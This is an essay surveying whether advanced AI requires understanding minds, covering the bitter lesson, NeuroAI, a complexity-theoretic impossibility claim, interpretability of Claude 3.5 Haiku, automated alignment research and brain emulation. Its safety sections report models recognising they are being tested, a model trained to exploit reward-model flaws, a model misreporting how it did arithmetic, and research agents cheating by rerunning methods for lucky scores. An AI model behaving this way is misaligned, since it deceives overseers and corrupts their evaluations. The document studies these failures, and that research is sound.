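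The computer scientist Richard Sutton gave a historical reason to expect this in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. He argued that, over seventy years of AI research, general methods that use growing computation had beaten methods that rely on human knowledge of a subject. The program that defeated the world chess champion in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. Twenty years later, search combined with learning also prevailed in Go. In speech recognition, statistical methods overtook programs that contained expert knowledge of words and the vocal tract. Sutton concluded that building in human knowledge usually helped at first but later held progress back.

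Allen and Greaves thought the contents of minds were hopelessly complex and concluded that AI would take a very long time. Sutton agreed about the complexity but concluded that researchers should stop trying to write those contents down and instead build methods that can discover them.

The record since 2019 mostly supports his view. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as its predecessor, and could translate or answer questions after seeing a few examples. Nobody had programmed a theory of translation into it. More computation, and then reinforcement learning, produced the systems that now write training code for their own successors. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI has described AI as "grown more than designed".

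People still design part of the systems they grow. The transformer, the type of network behind current language models, was invented in 2017, and enlarging earlier networks would not have worked as well. Sutton has also doubted that language models are a clean example of his lesson. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that they learn from what people have written, whereas he wants machines to learn from their own experience. Developers built these models without a theory of human thought, but they relied on an enormous amount of human writing, and nobody knows how far the same methods would have gone without it.

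### What neuroscience contributed

Demis Hassabis and colleagues (2017), in *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence*, argued that studying the brain had helped AI more than this history suggests. They said it can suggest new algorithms, and can also support an existing one by showing that the brain does something similar, which is a reason to keep working on it. Many of the well-known examples are partly or wholly help of the second kind.

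Artificial neurons came from biology. In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described a simplified nerve cell that fires when its inputs reach a threshold, and neural networks still consist of units descended from it. The convolutional network, which applies the same pattern detector at every position in an image, comes closest to a design borrowed from the brain. It descends from a network that Kunihiko Fukushima built in 1980, modeled on cells that David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel had found in the visual cortex of cats. But backpropagation, the procedure that calculates how to adjust each connection, came from mathematics, and neuroscientists still dispute whether the brain does anything like it.

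The basic idea of reinforcement learning came from psychologists who studied how animals learn from reward. One of its main algorithms, temporal-difference learning, corrects each prediction of future reward by comparing it with the next prediction. Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague showed in 1997 that dopamine cells in monkeys fire in a pattern much like this correction. By then the algorithm was about a decade old, so the finding supported a design that AI researchers already had.

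Replay is harder to trace to neuroscience. The DQN stored its past experience of a game and trained on random samples of it, which Hassabis and colleagues connect with the hippocampus, a brain region that reactivates recent experience during rest. But Long-Ji Lin had introduced the technique in 1992, two years before Matthew Wilson and Bruce McNaughton reported that cells in the hippocampus of sleeping rats repeat their waking activity. The engineers cannot have taken the design from those recordings, though older theories of memory may have influenced their work.

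In *Catalyzing next-generation artificial intelligence through NeuroAI* (2023), Anthony Zador and colleagues argued that the next advances in AI would again depend on neuroscience. They meant advances in skills that people share with other animals, such as moving around and handling objects in an unpredictable world. They proposed an "embodied Turing test", in which an artificial animal has to behave like its living counterpart. The success of language models is weak evidence against their view, because text contains far less information about how to move than about how to reason. Still, their claim is about what would help, and a robotics company could try to reach the same skills with more data and larger networks, as developers of language models did.

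Much of the influence now runs from AI to the study of minds. Lake and colleagues mention that networks trained to recognise objects can predict the responses of nerve cells in the visual cortex of monkeys and people. *Naturalistic Computational Cognitive Science* (2025) urges researchers to study minds in richer, more natural settings, partly because of what AI has revealed about the computational challenges there. It reviews evidence that simple laboratory tasks can give a distorted picture of the mind. In one experiment, people's moral judgements about a runaway trolley were very different when they experienced the situation in virtual reality instead of reading about it. If cognitive science has relied too much on artificial tasks, its theories would have been an uncertain guide for anyone who had waited for them before building AI.

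### Whether learning human-like cognition is intractable

*Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) claims to prove mathematically that nobody can feasibly create human-like or human-level cognition by learning from data. If the proof is sound, the success of machine learning is an illusion. The paper grants that cognition is a form of computation, so a suitable program exists, but argues that finding it would take an astronomical amount of time and data.

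They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has perfect data and any learning method that anyone could ever invent. She can draw as many examples as she likes from a distribution D, each consisting of a situation s and something a human might do in it. Call the set of all possible behaviours B, and the set of human behaviours in situation s B_s. Dr. Ingenia must find a program A, no longer than some limit K, for which

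Pr[ A(s) is in B_s ] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n)

The left side is the probability that the program does something human-like. The fraction on the right is the probability of doing so by picking a behaviour at random. The number n is the length of the description of a situation, and ε(n) is a margin that may shrink as n grows, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n. If a situation allows ten behaviours and two are human-like, the program has to pick a human-like one only slightly more than 20% of the time. Dr. Ingenia's method can sometimes fail, as long as its chance of success is not negligible. Van Rooij and colleagues call this problem AI-by-Learning.

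The proof connects it with another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance. The task is to look at examples of an input x and a single digit y, either 0 or 1, and tell whether a short, fast program can predict y perfectly or no program of that length can do noticeably better than a coin toss. One of the two is guaranteed to be true. Shuichi Hirahara's 2022 work implies that this problem is NP-hard. Most computer scientists believe that the hardest problems in a large, well-studied class have no efficient method of solution, and if they are right, Perfect-vs-Chance has none either.

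Suppose that Dr. Ingenia had an efficient method for AI-by-Learning. One could give it the examples from Perfect-vs-Chance, treating each x as a situation and each y as a behaviour, run it many times, test each resulting program on fresh examples, and keep the best. If that program clearly beat a coin toss, the perfect program must exist, and if not, it almost certainly doesn't. This would solve Perfect-vs-Chance efficiently, which is impossible on the usual assumption, so Dr. Ingenia has no such method. Van Rooij and colleagues call this the Ingenia Theorem. Kurzweil's argument from the genome therefore has a gap, since a short program can exist and still be infeasible to find from examples of what it does.

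Van Rooij and colleagues say that any AI system built in the next few decades will be a "decoy" that fails to match human behaviour even approximately, with errors spread over exponentially many situations. They argue that assembling a mind from separately learned abilities would not help, because an efficient way to make and combine the parts would be an efficient way to make the whole.

The computer scientist Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, replied that D changes its meaning during the proof. D is the distribution of human behaviour in the story about Dr. Ingenia, but in the proof it can be any distribution that a computer can efficiently sample from. The examples in Perfect-vs-Chance need not be related to people, so a method that learned human behaviour very well could fail on them without contradiction. The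 proof shows that no efficient method learns every such distribution. Computer scientists already knew that some easily computed functions are infeasible to learn, such as those based on the scrambling functions used in cryptography.

Guerzhoy shows that the proof, if it worked, would also rule out things machines can already do. The mathematics is not specific to cognition, so replacing "human behaviour" with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, would "prove" that no machine can feasibly learn to classify them. Neural networks learned to do that in 2012. The same proof would also rule out learning to tell dark images from bright ones. Some collections of images are infeasible to learn, but ImageNet's photographs have a structure that makes them manageable, and convolutional networks succeeded because they were biased towards that kind of structure.

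Human behaviour has structure too, since people's chess moves mostly obey the rules of chess and their sentences mostly obey grammar. A defender of the theorem might answer that people can carry out any algorithm, including the unlearnable ones. Guerzhoy doubts this, because people have little working memory and do long calculations on paper. If the training data include the written steps, the learning problem may become much easier. He does not claim to have shown that human behaviour is feasible to learn. Settling that question would require describing the distribution of human behaviour precisely enough to prove something about it, which nobody has done.

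Guerzhoy's objection is decisive against the theorem as a result about human cognition, and therefore also against the conclusions about existing systems. Van Rooij and colleagues reason that developers use feasible procedures, that no feasible procedure solves the problem, and that the resulting systems must be far from human-like. The middle step holds only for the worst distributions. Language models already predict what people will write next far better than chance, which exceeds the theorem's low standard. This doesn't refute the theorem, because it concerns how difficulty grows as situations become longer and implies nothing definite about any particular length. For the same reason, nobody can use it to work out how well a particular system performs.

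Van Rooij and colleagues also cite studies in which systems that looked human-like failed more careful tests. Those studies are good evidence about the systems they examined, even without a theorem. But van Rooij and colleagues also say that anyone who finds a system very human-like has not tested it critically enough, which would discount any contrary result in advance. Their narrower point, that nobody has shown human-level AI to be inevitable, still holds, and Guerzhoy accepts it.

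Even if the proof were valid, it would not show that advanced AI is out of reach. In the problem it describes, success means resembling people, but Good's machine only has to outperform them. Under the proof's standard, a winning chess move would be an error if no human would play it.

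## Whether making advanced AI safe requires understanding minds

The steering argument could hold even if people can build advanced AI without understanding minds. To make such AI do what they intend when they can't check everything it does, developers might need to understand how human brains produce concern for other people, what happens inside a particular trained network, or how behaviour learned in training carries over to new situations. Progress on one may do little for the others. Developers might also manage without any of them, by testing their systems and retraining them when they misbehave.

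### Byrnes's programme on social instincts

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who turned to AI safety, studies how the human brain produces social instincts. He worries less about language models than about a future kind of AI that learns as the brain does, which he thinks could arrive in the 2030s. In *My AGI safety research*, a review of his work in 2024, he describes a "Learning Subsystem" that includes the cortex, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum and acquires its knowledge during a person's life. He also describes a "Steering Subsystem", roughly the hypothalamus and brainstem, that contains innate reactions and drives. In his account, it makes pain unpleasant and food rewarding, which shapes what the rest of the brain learns to want.

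A brain-like AI would need a substitute for the Steering Subsystem. In reinforcement learning, this is the reward function, the rule that scores what the system does. Byrnes thinks programmers might base it on the circuits that make people care about one another. He says raising the machine in a loving family would not be enough, because children respond to their families with drives they already have.

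Byrnes has been puzzled since 2019 by how an innate circuit could respond to something like a friend's suffering. People learn the concept of a particular friend, and the cortex stores it as an unlabelled pattern that the genome can't specify in advance. His tentative answer begins with cues that the brainstem recognises without learning, such as a human face or voice. The brain learns to predict these cues, so the prediction can signal that someone is thinking about another person. Circuits that have learned to predict the thinker's own pain may also respond weakly to the thought of another person's pain. An innate circuit that received both signals could make the thought unpleasant, which would be a simple form of compassion.

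In the last post of *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety* (2022), Byrnes rated several research programmes, giving five stars to reverse-engineering social instincts and "negative 5 stars" to working out the details of the brain's learning algorithms. He chose these ratings because he wants people to know how to use brain-like AI safely long before they can build it. His response to the objection that studying the brain hastens AI is therefore to be selective about which part of the brain to study.

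The programme's value depends on the development of a kind of AI that doesn't yet exist. Language models also learn from rewards, but they have no obvious equivalent of the circuits Byrnes describes. Even in a brain-like system, copying human social instincts could go wrong. Those instincts include spite and the pursuit of status, and they evolved among creatures of roughly equal power. Someone who knew exactly how they work would still have to choose which to copy and check what they led to in a machine. According to a summary of *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, Byrnes's revised series makes the design of reward functions a research priority alongside reverse-engineering the instincts.

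Berg (2021), in *The Dark Side of Cognition Hypothesis*, also wants to give AI human-like values. He argues that researchers have neglected the subject because people can't observe their own valuing well. He distinguishes descriptive cognition, which models the world, from normative cognition, which decides what matters. As evidence of the neglect, he notes that only three of 23 sections in Lake and colleagues' paper on human-like machines touch on normative cognition. But his claim that descriptive cognition cannot model normative cognition at all is too strong. Neuroscientists can study valuing from the outside even if introspection fails, as the work on dopamine and reward shows.

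### Other proposals from neuroscience

Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024), in *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, collected eight ways neuroscience might help make AI safe. They start by observing that humans are the only known agents with general intelligence, and that humans cope with unfamiliar situations and can cooperate. They acknowledge that humans also wage war and favour their own groups, so they want to copy only selected properties of the mind.

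The most literal proposal is to map a brain's connections, measure its activity and simulate it in biophysical detail. Mineault and colleagues think this is probably many years away and would use computation very inefficiently. A less demanding alternative is an "embodied digital twin", a network trained to predict recorded brain activity and behaviour and then put in control of a simulated body. But the recordings cover a limited range of situations, and the twin might act quite differently from the original in others.

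Copying a single ability may be easier than copying a whole mind. Image-recognition networks can misclassify a picture after changes too small for a person to notice. Researchers could train a network to predict how an animal's sensory neurons respond, find out what makes the animal's perception robust, and build those features into AI. This might stop a self-driving car from misreading a sign, but a machine with accurate perception can still have bad goals.

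Developers could also fine-tune an existing AI system on brain data, adjusting it until things that produce similar activity in a human brain also produce similar activity in the network, in the hope that it would generalise more as people do. But brain recordings are noisy and scarce compared with text, and a network could match them during laboratory tasks without matching people's judgement in other situations.

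Another proposal is to scale up Bayesian models of cognition, programs that represent hypotheses explicitly and adjust their probabilities as evidence arrives. People could inspect such a program's beliefs more easily than a neural network's. Sutton's history of AI counts against this approach, because structures that people designed have usually performed worse than large-scale learning. Mineault and colleagues hope to combine these models with large trained networks, which might narrow the performance gap but would make the system somewhat harder to inspect.

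Two proposals concern goals. One is to work out which rewards and penalties drive learning in the brain, partly through inverse reinforcement learning, which infers goals from behaviour. But different goals can explain the same behaviour. Someone who loses a chess game may have wanted to lose or may have played badly. The other proposal is to train AI in a sequence of environments modelled on the evolution of animals, so that it acquires safeguards similar to theirs. But evolution produced deception and aggression as well as cooperation, and nobody knows how to reproduce only the conditions that favoured cooperation.

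Mineault and colleagues also suggest using the methods of neuroscience to study AI systems. Standard methods can mislead even with perfect recordings, as Jonas and Kording found when they applied them to a microprocessor. Interpretability researchers have equally complete access to their networks, but they have still had to develop better methods of analysis.

### Tracing how a language model adds two numbers

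Single neurons in a language model are hard to interpret because most respond to many unrelated things. The usual explanation is that the network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many of them. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues dealt with this by training a more interpretable network to replace part of the original.

The researchers applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024. The stand-in has 30 million units called features, of which about 235 are active at a time. A researcher can often tell what a feature represents by reading passages that activate it. The researchers then calculate how much each active feature contributes to the others and to the output, and remove the weak contributions. This leaves a diagram of the main steps from prompt to answer. Since the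 diagram describes the stand-in, they test it by suppressing features in the original model and checking whether the output changes as expected.

Haiku adds 36 and 59 by doing two calculations in parallel. One estimates the size of the answer. Features for numbers near 36 and near 60 activate a feature for sums near 92. The other finds the last digit. Features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 activate a feature that works like an entry in an addition table, which then activates a feature for sums ending in 5. The two results together produce 95.

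When the researchers suppressed the feature for numbers ending in 6, Haiku answered 98, as though it had added 9 to 9 but kept its estimate of the sum's size. When they suppressed the feature for numbers ending in 9, it answered 91, although adding 6 to 6 in the same way would give 92. The diagram correctly shows the two calculations but is incomplete.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) also asked Haiku how it had reached 95. It replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens, the method taught in school, but the tracing shows that it used a different method. Lindsey and colleagues explain that a model learns to produce explanations by imitating those in its training data, and learns to add by a separate process. Anyone checking whether an AI system is safe therefore can't simply ask it how it reached a decision.

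The method also revealed features for words that Haiku had not yet written. When Haiku was completing a rhyme for "grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" became active before the second line began. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the line changed so that it could end in "habit". They found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined.

Lindsey and colleagues say that their diagrams gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even these captured only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. In a smaller model, the stand-in's most likely next word matched the original's in about half of the test cases, which excluded words the original predicted wrongly or with high confidence. For Haiku, the stand-in's normalised error in reproducing the layers it replaced was about 22%. The method also doesn't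 explain why the model draws information from some earlier words and not others. These figures don't measure the percentage of behaviour that researchers understand, and there is no agreed way to measure it.

This method falls far short of a safety inspection. Lindsey and colleagues think that looking for a dangerous plan and finding none would be only modest evidence that the model was safe, because the method could easily have missed one.

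### Amodei's race

In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, published in April 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that interpretability must improve before AI becomes overwhelmingly powerful. He reasons that training might produce a system that deceives people, and that its behaviour would then be poor evidence of its aims. He compares testing for deceit to asking someone whether they are a terrorist, where the answer may tell you something but you can't rely on it.

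Dario Amodei wanted an "MRI for AI", a scan that would find most kinds of problem in an advanced model, and expected one within five to ten years. But he also thought that AI equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive in 2026 or 2027. He asked companies to spend more on interpretability and governments to restrict exports of AI chips. He thought the restrictions could give democracies a lead of one or two years, part of which they could use to improve interpretability. Even a two-year delay might not be enough, since powerful AI could then arrive in 2029 and the scan no earlier than 2030. He thought each advance in interpretability would still help to find some problems. Anthropic aimed for interpretability to detect most model problems reliably by 2027.

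By 2026 the methods had become more practical. Anthropic describes a move from mapping mechanisms to applying its techniques to real models to detect unsafe behaviour or dishonest reasoning. *Natural language autoencoders*, an Anthropic paper, reports results from a technique that turns a model's internal activity into plain-language descriptions. The technique was applied to Claude's work on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems that developers use to measure ability. On 26% of the problems, the descriptions showed signs that Claude recognised it was being tested. The figure was under 1% in ordinary conversations that users had agreed to share. The signs appeared even when the model almost never mentioned being tested in its output.

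This supports Amodei's point that outward behaviour can hide something important. But a plain-language description can also be wrong, and detecting that a model recognises a test is much easier than detecting most of its problems. Meanwhile, capability has continued to rise quickly. In introducing *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called for broader measures than technical alignment and monitoring.

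### How learned behaviour carries over

Every developer has to infer how a system will behave in new situations from a limited number of examples. The oldest mathematical results about learning say when this inference is sound. Suppose a developer has a fixed set of |H| possible programs and uses n independent examples to choose one. With probability at least 1 − δ, the gap between the program's error rate on those examples and its error rate on new ones is at most

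√[ (ln |H| + ln(2/δ)) / 2n ]

The gap shrinks with more examples and widens with more possible programs. This guarantee is nearly useless for a large network. Two billion parameters of 16 bits each allow 2^(32 billion) possible programs, so guaranteeing a gap below ten percentage points would take more than a trillion independent examples. In practice, networks generalise far better than this worst case, and nobody fully understands why.

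The larger problem for safety is that the formula assumes new situations come from the same distribution as the training examples. A system with new powers, or one that has realised nobody is watching, may be in a situation unlike any in its training. Two networks that behave identically on every training example can still behave differently in such a situation.

Training can also have much wider effects than intended. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples of computer code with undisclosed security flaws. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to some questions unrelated to code. A theory of generalisation ought to predict when narrow training will have such broad effects.

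Interpretability offers a partial substitute for such a theory. Lindsey and colleagues examined a model that other researchers had trained to exploit flaws in reward models, the programs that score answers during training. One supposed flaw was a preference for chocolate in recipes. When asked for the best ingredient in soup, the model answered "Chocolate". Lindsey's group traced the computation behind this answer and found a strong, specific link between recipes and chocolate, along with a weaker influence from features representing the flaws in general. Those general features were active in every conversation, even when they were irrelevant to the subject. Someone who saw only the answer could not have told whether the model had learned a habit about recipes or a broader tendency to seek high scores from reward models.

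The same approach can show that a useful mechanism generalises. Haiku's feature for adding 6 and 9 was also active when the model completed the year in a reference to volume 36 of a scientific journal. Replacing it with the feature for adding 9 and 9 changed the predicted year from 1995 to 1998. But researchers discover such reuse one case at a time, and cannot yet infer from it how a system will behave in untested situations.

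### Testing and retraining without a theory

AI developers might be able to make advanced AI safe without fully understanding how it works. Doctors have used general anaesthetics since the 1840s without a complete account of how they work, and know from trials and long experience which doses are safe. Developers could similarly test for bad behaviour, train it away, and test again on cases the training did not cover. Much of this work can now be automated. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, March 2026) describes an AI agent that reduced failures such as flattery and political bias in language models with little human help.

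In August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner reported a larger experiment in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. They chose ten failures, including deception, flattery, invented facts and compliance with disguised harmful requests. Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to correct each failure in a small open model with 2 to 7 billion parameters. The agents read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour on one chip and shared the result, repeating the process for up to 48 hours. They could not see the test questions or copy answers from a stronger model.

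Three to five public tests measured each failure. On each test, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved,

(new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

A model that rose from 0.6 to 0.8 would score 0.5. Chen and colleagues combined the test scores with a geometric mean, so a method that made no improvement on one test scored zero overall. They rejected methods that clearly reduced the model's general abilities. They also used another test that the agents never saw, and had a separate AI auditor invent new scenarios over several turns of conversation.

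For each failure, the leading method improved on the untrained model in the hidden test. Selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and they reduced almost all the failures in the conversational audits. Optimising for a single public test did not produce improvements that generalised, so the variety of tests mattered.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced safety researchers for ideas, allowing up to eight hours for each. The ideas covered seven of the failures, and the best automated method beat the best human one on all seven. On deception, Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports scores of 85% for the automated method and 20% for the human one. The comparison favored the agents, because the people could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts. The results still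 show that agents can search through many methods cheaply.

The models became worse at following detailed instructions in all ten cases, by about 10 to 12 percentage points in five of them, and some of the improvement may be linked to these losses. The losses passed the check because it could reliably detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points, so it rules out a collapse in ability but not a smaller loss that users would notice.

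Chen and colleagues then used a weaker model to correct a stronger one, which is closer to the problem developers will face. In about 60 hours, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data that raised an early version of Opus 4.8 to 65% on safety audits. The released version, after Anthropic's full safety training, scored 72%. Sonnet used only about 2,400 examples, although the early version had already received some safety training.

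These results are good evidence that developers can reduce known, measurable failures without a theory of minds, but weaker evidence that they can do without understanding altogether. For disguised harmful requests, one method the agents used was to edit an internal direction that controls refusal, which interpretability researchers had discovered in 2024. The agents therefore relied on other people's understanding of networks, even though they did not need to add to it.

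The experiment also left the most worrying failures untested. An agent can't improve a score for a failure that nobody has thought to measure, and a system that recognises tests may score well without changing how it behaves elsewhere. Chen and colleagues did not check whether the improvements survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. Their agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by rerunning a method in the hope of a lucky score. None of these attempts produced a reported result, but the agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection. The training runs were also only half an hour long. Some failures may appear only after an AI system has worked on a task for days, and agents correcting those would have far fewer chances to learn from their mistakes.

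## Brain emulation and evolution as evidence that human-level machines are possible

Anyone who worries about controlling a superhuman machine assumes that people can first build a human-level one. This assumption is Chalmers's equivalence premise. In 2010 he defended it with two arguments, one from brain emulation and one from evolution, that don't depend on how good AI was at the time.

### Chalmers's two arguments

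The emulation argument goes like this:

1. The human brain is a machine.
2. People will have the capacity to emulate this machine before long.
3. If they emulate it, there will be AI.
4. So, absent defeaters, there will be AI before long.

Chalmers uses "machine" to mean a complex system whose parts obey laws and interact in lawful ways. Every other organ seems to be a machine in this sense, and he sees no reason to think the brain is different. He supports the second premise by arguing that people could in principle simulate small-scale physical processes as closely as they like, and so could simulate anything made of them. The third premise follows almost by definition, because an emulation copies the brain's internal processes well enough to reproduce roughly human patterns of behaviour, and Chalmers counts a system that behaves that way as intelligent.

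The evolution argument is shorter:

1. Evolution produced human-level intelligence mechanically and without a miracle.
2. If evolution did that, people can produce AI before long.
3. So, absent defeaters, there will be AI before long.

Engineers have foresight, which evolution lacked, so they should be able to produce human-level intelligence much faster. In both arguments, the second premise combines a claim about what is possible with a claim about time, and someone can accept the claim about possibility but reject the one about time.

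### Gödel's theorem, rules and bodies

The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that the mind cannot be a machine, and the physicist Roger Penrose later developed the argument. Both relied on a theorem Kurt Gödel proved in 1931. Gödel showed that for any consistent set of axioms and mechanical rules, F, that is strong enough for basic arithmetic, one can construct a true sentence, G(F), that F cannot prove. Lucas and Penrose argued that if a mathematician's mind were a machine, everything the mathematician could prove would come from some such F. But the mathematician can see that G(F) is true, they argued, so the mind is not F, and the same reasoning works for any other F.

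The argument's weak point is its assumption that F is consistent. The mathematician can prove only that G(F) is true if F is consistent, and for ordinary systems F can prove that conditional too. To prove G(F) itself, the mathematician would have to know that F is consistent. Nobody knows this about the whole of their own reasoning, and an F that described a human brain would be far too long to check. The philosopher Paul Benacerraf concluded in 1967 that the argument shows at most that, if people are machines, they cannot know which machines they are.

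Chalmers also thinks the Gödel argument fails, but his reply in the 2010 paper does not depend on that. Penrose holds that the brain uses quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce. Chalmers replies that, if so, people could build artificial systems that use the same processes, because nothing in his argument requires AI to be a conventional computer. Human-level AI would then still be possible but would take longer. Today's digital computers would not be suitable, so engineers would need to discover an unknown kind of physics in the brain and build new hardware around it.

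The logician Selmer Bringsjord held a similar view of humans and argued that ordinary computers can never produce a system that computes more than they do. He concluded that AI can never reach superintelligence. In his 2012 reply, Chalmers pointed out that mice, apes and Einstein may all belong to the same computational class. If they do, that class has plenty of room for greater intelligence.

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus objected in 1972 that human skill does not consist in following explicit rules. Chalmers answers that a mechanical system need not follow such rules either, and gives neural networks as an example. A network does run on a computer that follows rules, but those rules specify how to update numbers, not how to recognise a face. Chalmers's answer has held up well. Dreyfus's objection applies to the hand-written expert programs that lost out in Sutton's history of AI.

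Dreyfus also warned of a "first-step fallacy". Bishop's *The Singularity, or How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love AI* illustrates it with a monkey that climbs a tree and so gets a little nearer to the moon. Dreyfus's warning is a good reason not to forecast from early successes, but it doesn't show that human-level machines are impossible.

Other critics in the symposium on Chalmers's paper thought information processing leaves out something essential. For the neuroscientist Susan Greenfield it was understanding, for the cyberneticist Francis Heylighen it was embodiment, and for the psychiatrist Chris Nunn it was culture. Chalmers replied that people could give an AI system a robot body and other intelligent systems to interact with, or simulate the surroundings along with the brain. That would take more resources but would not make the project impossible.

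The objection Chalmers takes most seriously is a strong form of dualism, in which nonphysical processes help produce behaviour. He is sympathetic to some forms of dualism about consciousness. But he sees little evidence that anything nonphysical affects the brain in ways that people couldn't emulate, though he considers the question open.

### Behaviour without a mind

In an objection published in 1980, John Searle granted that a computer might behave exactly like a person, but argued that running a program is never enough for understanding. He imagined himself in a room, following a program's instructions for manipulating Chinese characters. His replies are in perfect Chinese, yet he understands none of it. Ned Block made a related point in 1981 with an imagined machine that stores every sensible conversation of a given length and looks up its next remark. It would talk as well as a person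 while doing nothing that anyone would call thinking. The machine could not exist, because its table of conversations would need more entries than there are atoms in the universe, but Block needed only its logical possibility to show that intelligence involves more than behaviour.

Chalmers believes that a system with the same internal computational structure as a brain would have the same mind. He doesn't need to prove this here, because he stipulates that only behaviour counts, which is reasonable for an argument about effects on the world.

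Under this stipulation, Block's table would count as intelligent, and the word "intelligent" loses much of its ordinary meaning. The argument no longer establishes whether human-level machines would be conscious or able to suffer, or whether a person would survive uploading, so Chalmers has to argue for those things separately. The stipulation also weakens the link between the singularity and the study of minds, because a machine could reach the human level by this measure without having a mind.

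Bishop uses the Chinese room, Penrose's argument and his own argument about consciousness to conclude that there will always be a "humanity gap", with some human abilities that computers never match. If "abilities" means performance, the Chinese room cannot support that conclusion, because Searle assumes the room's Chinese is perfect. Only Penrose's argument implies that computers must perform worse than people at something, and its reasoning has the gap about consistency.

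### From brain tissue to a running model

The standard account of how emulation would work comes from Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, a roadmap based on a workshop held in Oxford the year before. They distinguish emulation from simulation. Suppose a brain is in state x(t), receives input I and produces output O(t), so that

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)) and O(t) = g(x(t))

A model of the brain has its own state X(t) and rules F and G. It simulates the brain if, starting from a matching state, it gives the same outputs for the same inputs, within some tolerance. It emulates the brain if F is also the same as the brain's rule f, apart from a relabelling of the states. The model then behaves like the brain because it goes through the same steps. Even three neurons can behave chaotically, so a copy would soon diverge from the original in detail. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest a looser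 standard, in which the model's errors are smaller than the brain's own noise.

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference between a simulation and an emulation with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model might imitate the writer's style very well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it would probably invent one. An emulation would either have the memory or lack it. A simulation would serve Chalmers's purposes if it behaved well enough in every situation, but an emulation gives a reason to expect good behaviour in situations nobody has tested.

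Brain emulation has three stages. In scanning, technicians preserve a dead brain chemically, cut it into extremely thin slices and image each slice, probably with an electron microscope. In translation, software corrects distortions in the images, traces each cell from slice to slice, finds the synapses (the junctions where one neuron signals to another), identifies cell types and estimates how strongly each part responds. In simulation, a computer runs equations for all these parts together and connects them to a simulated or robotic body that has something to sense.

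How much detail to copy is an open question. Sandberg and Bostrom list eleven levels of detail, from whole functional modules at level 1 to quantum interactions at level 11. Copying less detail requires less computation but more understanding of what brain regions do. Most workshop participants thought an emulation would need a level between 4, a network of neurons that fire, and 6, which also includes the concentrations of chemicals in each part of a cell. They estimated that this would require images with a resolution of 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres. Two participants thought that early emulations might need level 8 or 9, which include the states and positions of protein complexes.

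Brain emulation assumes what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, meaning that small-scale processes are nearly independent of large-scale ones. Physicists can predict how a laser beam grows without following each atom because lasers have this property. Turbulent fluids lack it, since small eddies affect large ones. If brains have scale separation at some convenient scale, a model can ignore everything below that scale. Otherwise, emulation may be infeasible. According to Awret, the cultural theorist Arkady Plotnitsky objected to Chalmers that people can't simulate microphysical processes arbitrarily closely. Emulation won't require that precision if scale separation holds.

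Sandberg and Bostrom, like Chalmers, thought that emulation would need little theory of the brain as a whole. But they added that some functional understanding is unavoidable, because researchers have to know which data matter and how to test the result. So emulation gives people a reason to study brains, mostly at the level of cells and synapses, but much less reason to look for a theory of thought.

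Chalmers's argument also requires less of a brain model than uploading does. A model with the full range of typical human abilities would establish the equivalence premise even if it didn't have any particular person's memories, so its makers could combine data from many brains.

### What researchers have mapped

A connectome is a map of a nervous system's neurons and synapses. John White and colleagues published the first, of the worm *C. elegans*, in 1986 after about fifteen years of work, tracing neurons by hand on printed images. In 2024 Sven Dorkenwald and colleagues published the connectome of an adult fruit fly's whole brain. A group called MICrONS followed in 2025 with a cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, about 0.2% of its brain.

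| Tissue mapped | Neurons | Synapses | A human brain has more neurons by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm, whole nervous system (1986) | 300 | about 5,000 | 290 million |
| Fruit fly, whole brain (2024) | 139,255 | about 50 million | 620,000 |
| Human, 1 mm³ of cortex (2024) | about 16,000 | about 150 million | 5.4 million |
| Mouse, 1 mm³ of cortex (2025) | about 120,000 | 523 million | 720,000 |
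| Human, whole brain (estimate) | about 86 billion | 100 trillion or more | 1 |

The maps of the mammal samples are also less finished than the fly map. Software found the connections, and people have corrected only a small part of its work. In the human sample, they had fully checked 104 neurons by the time of the 2025 report.

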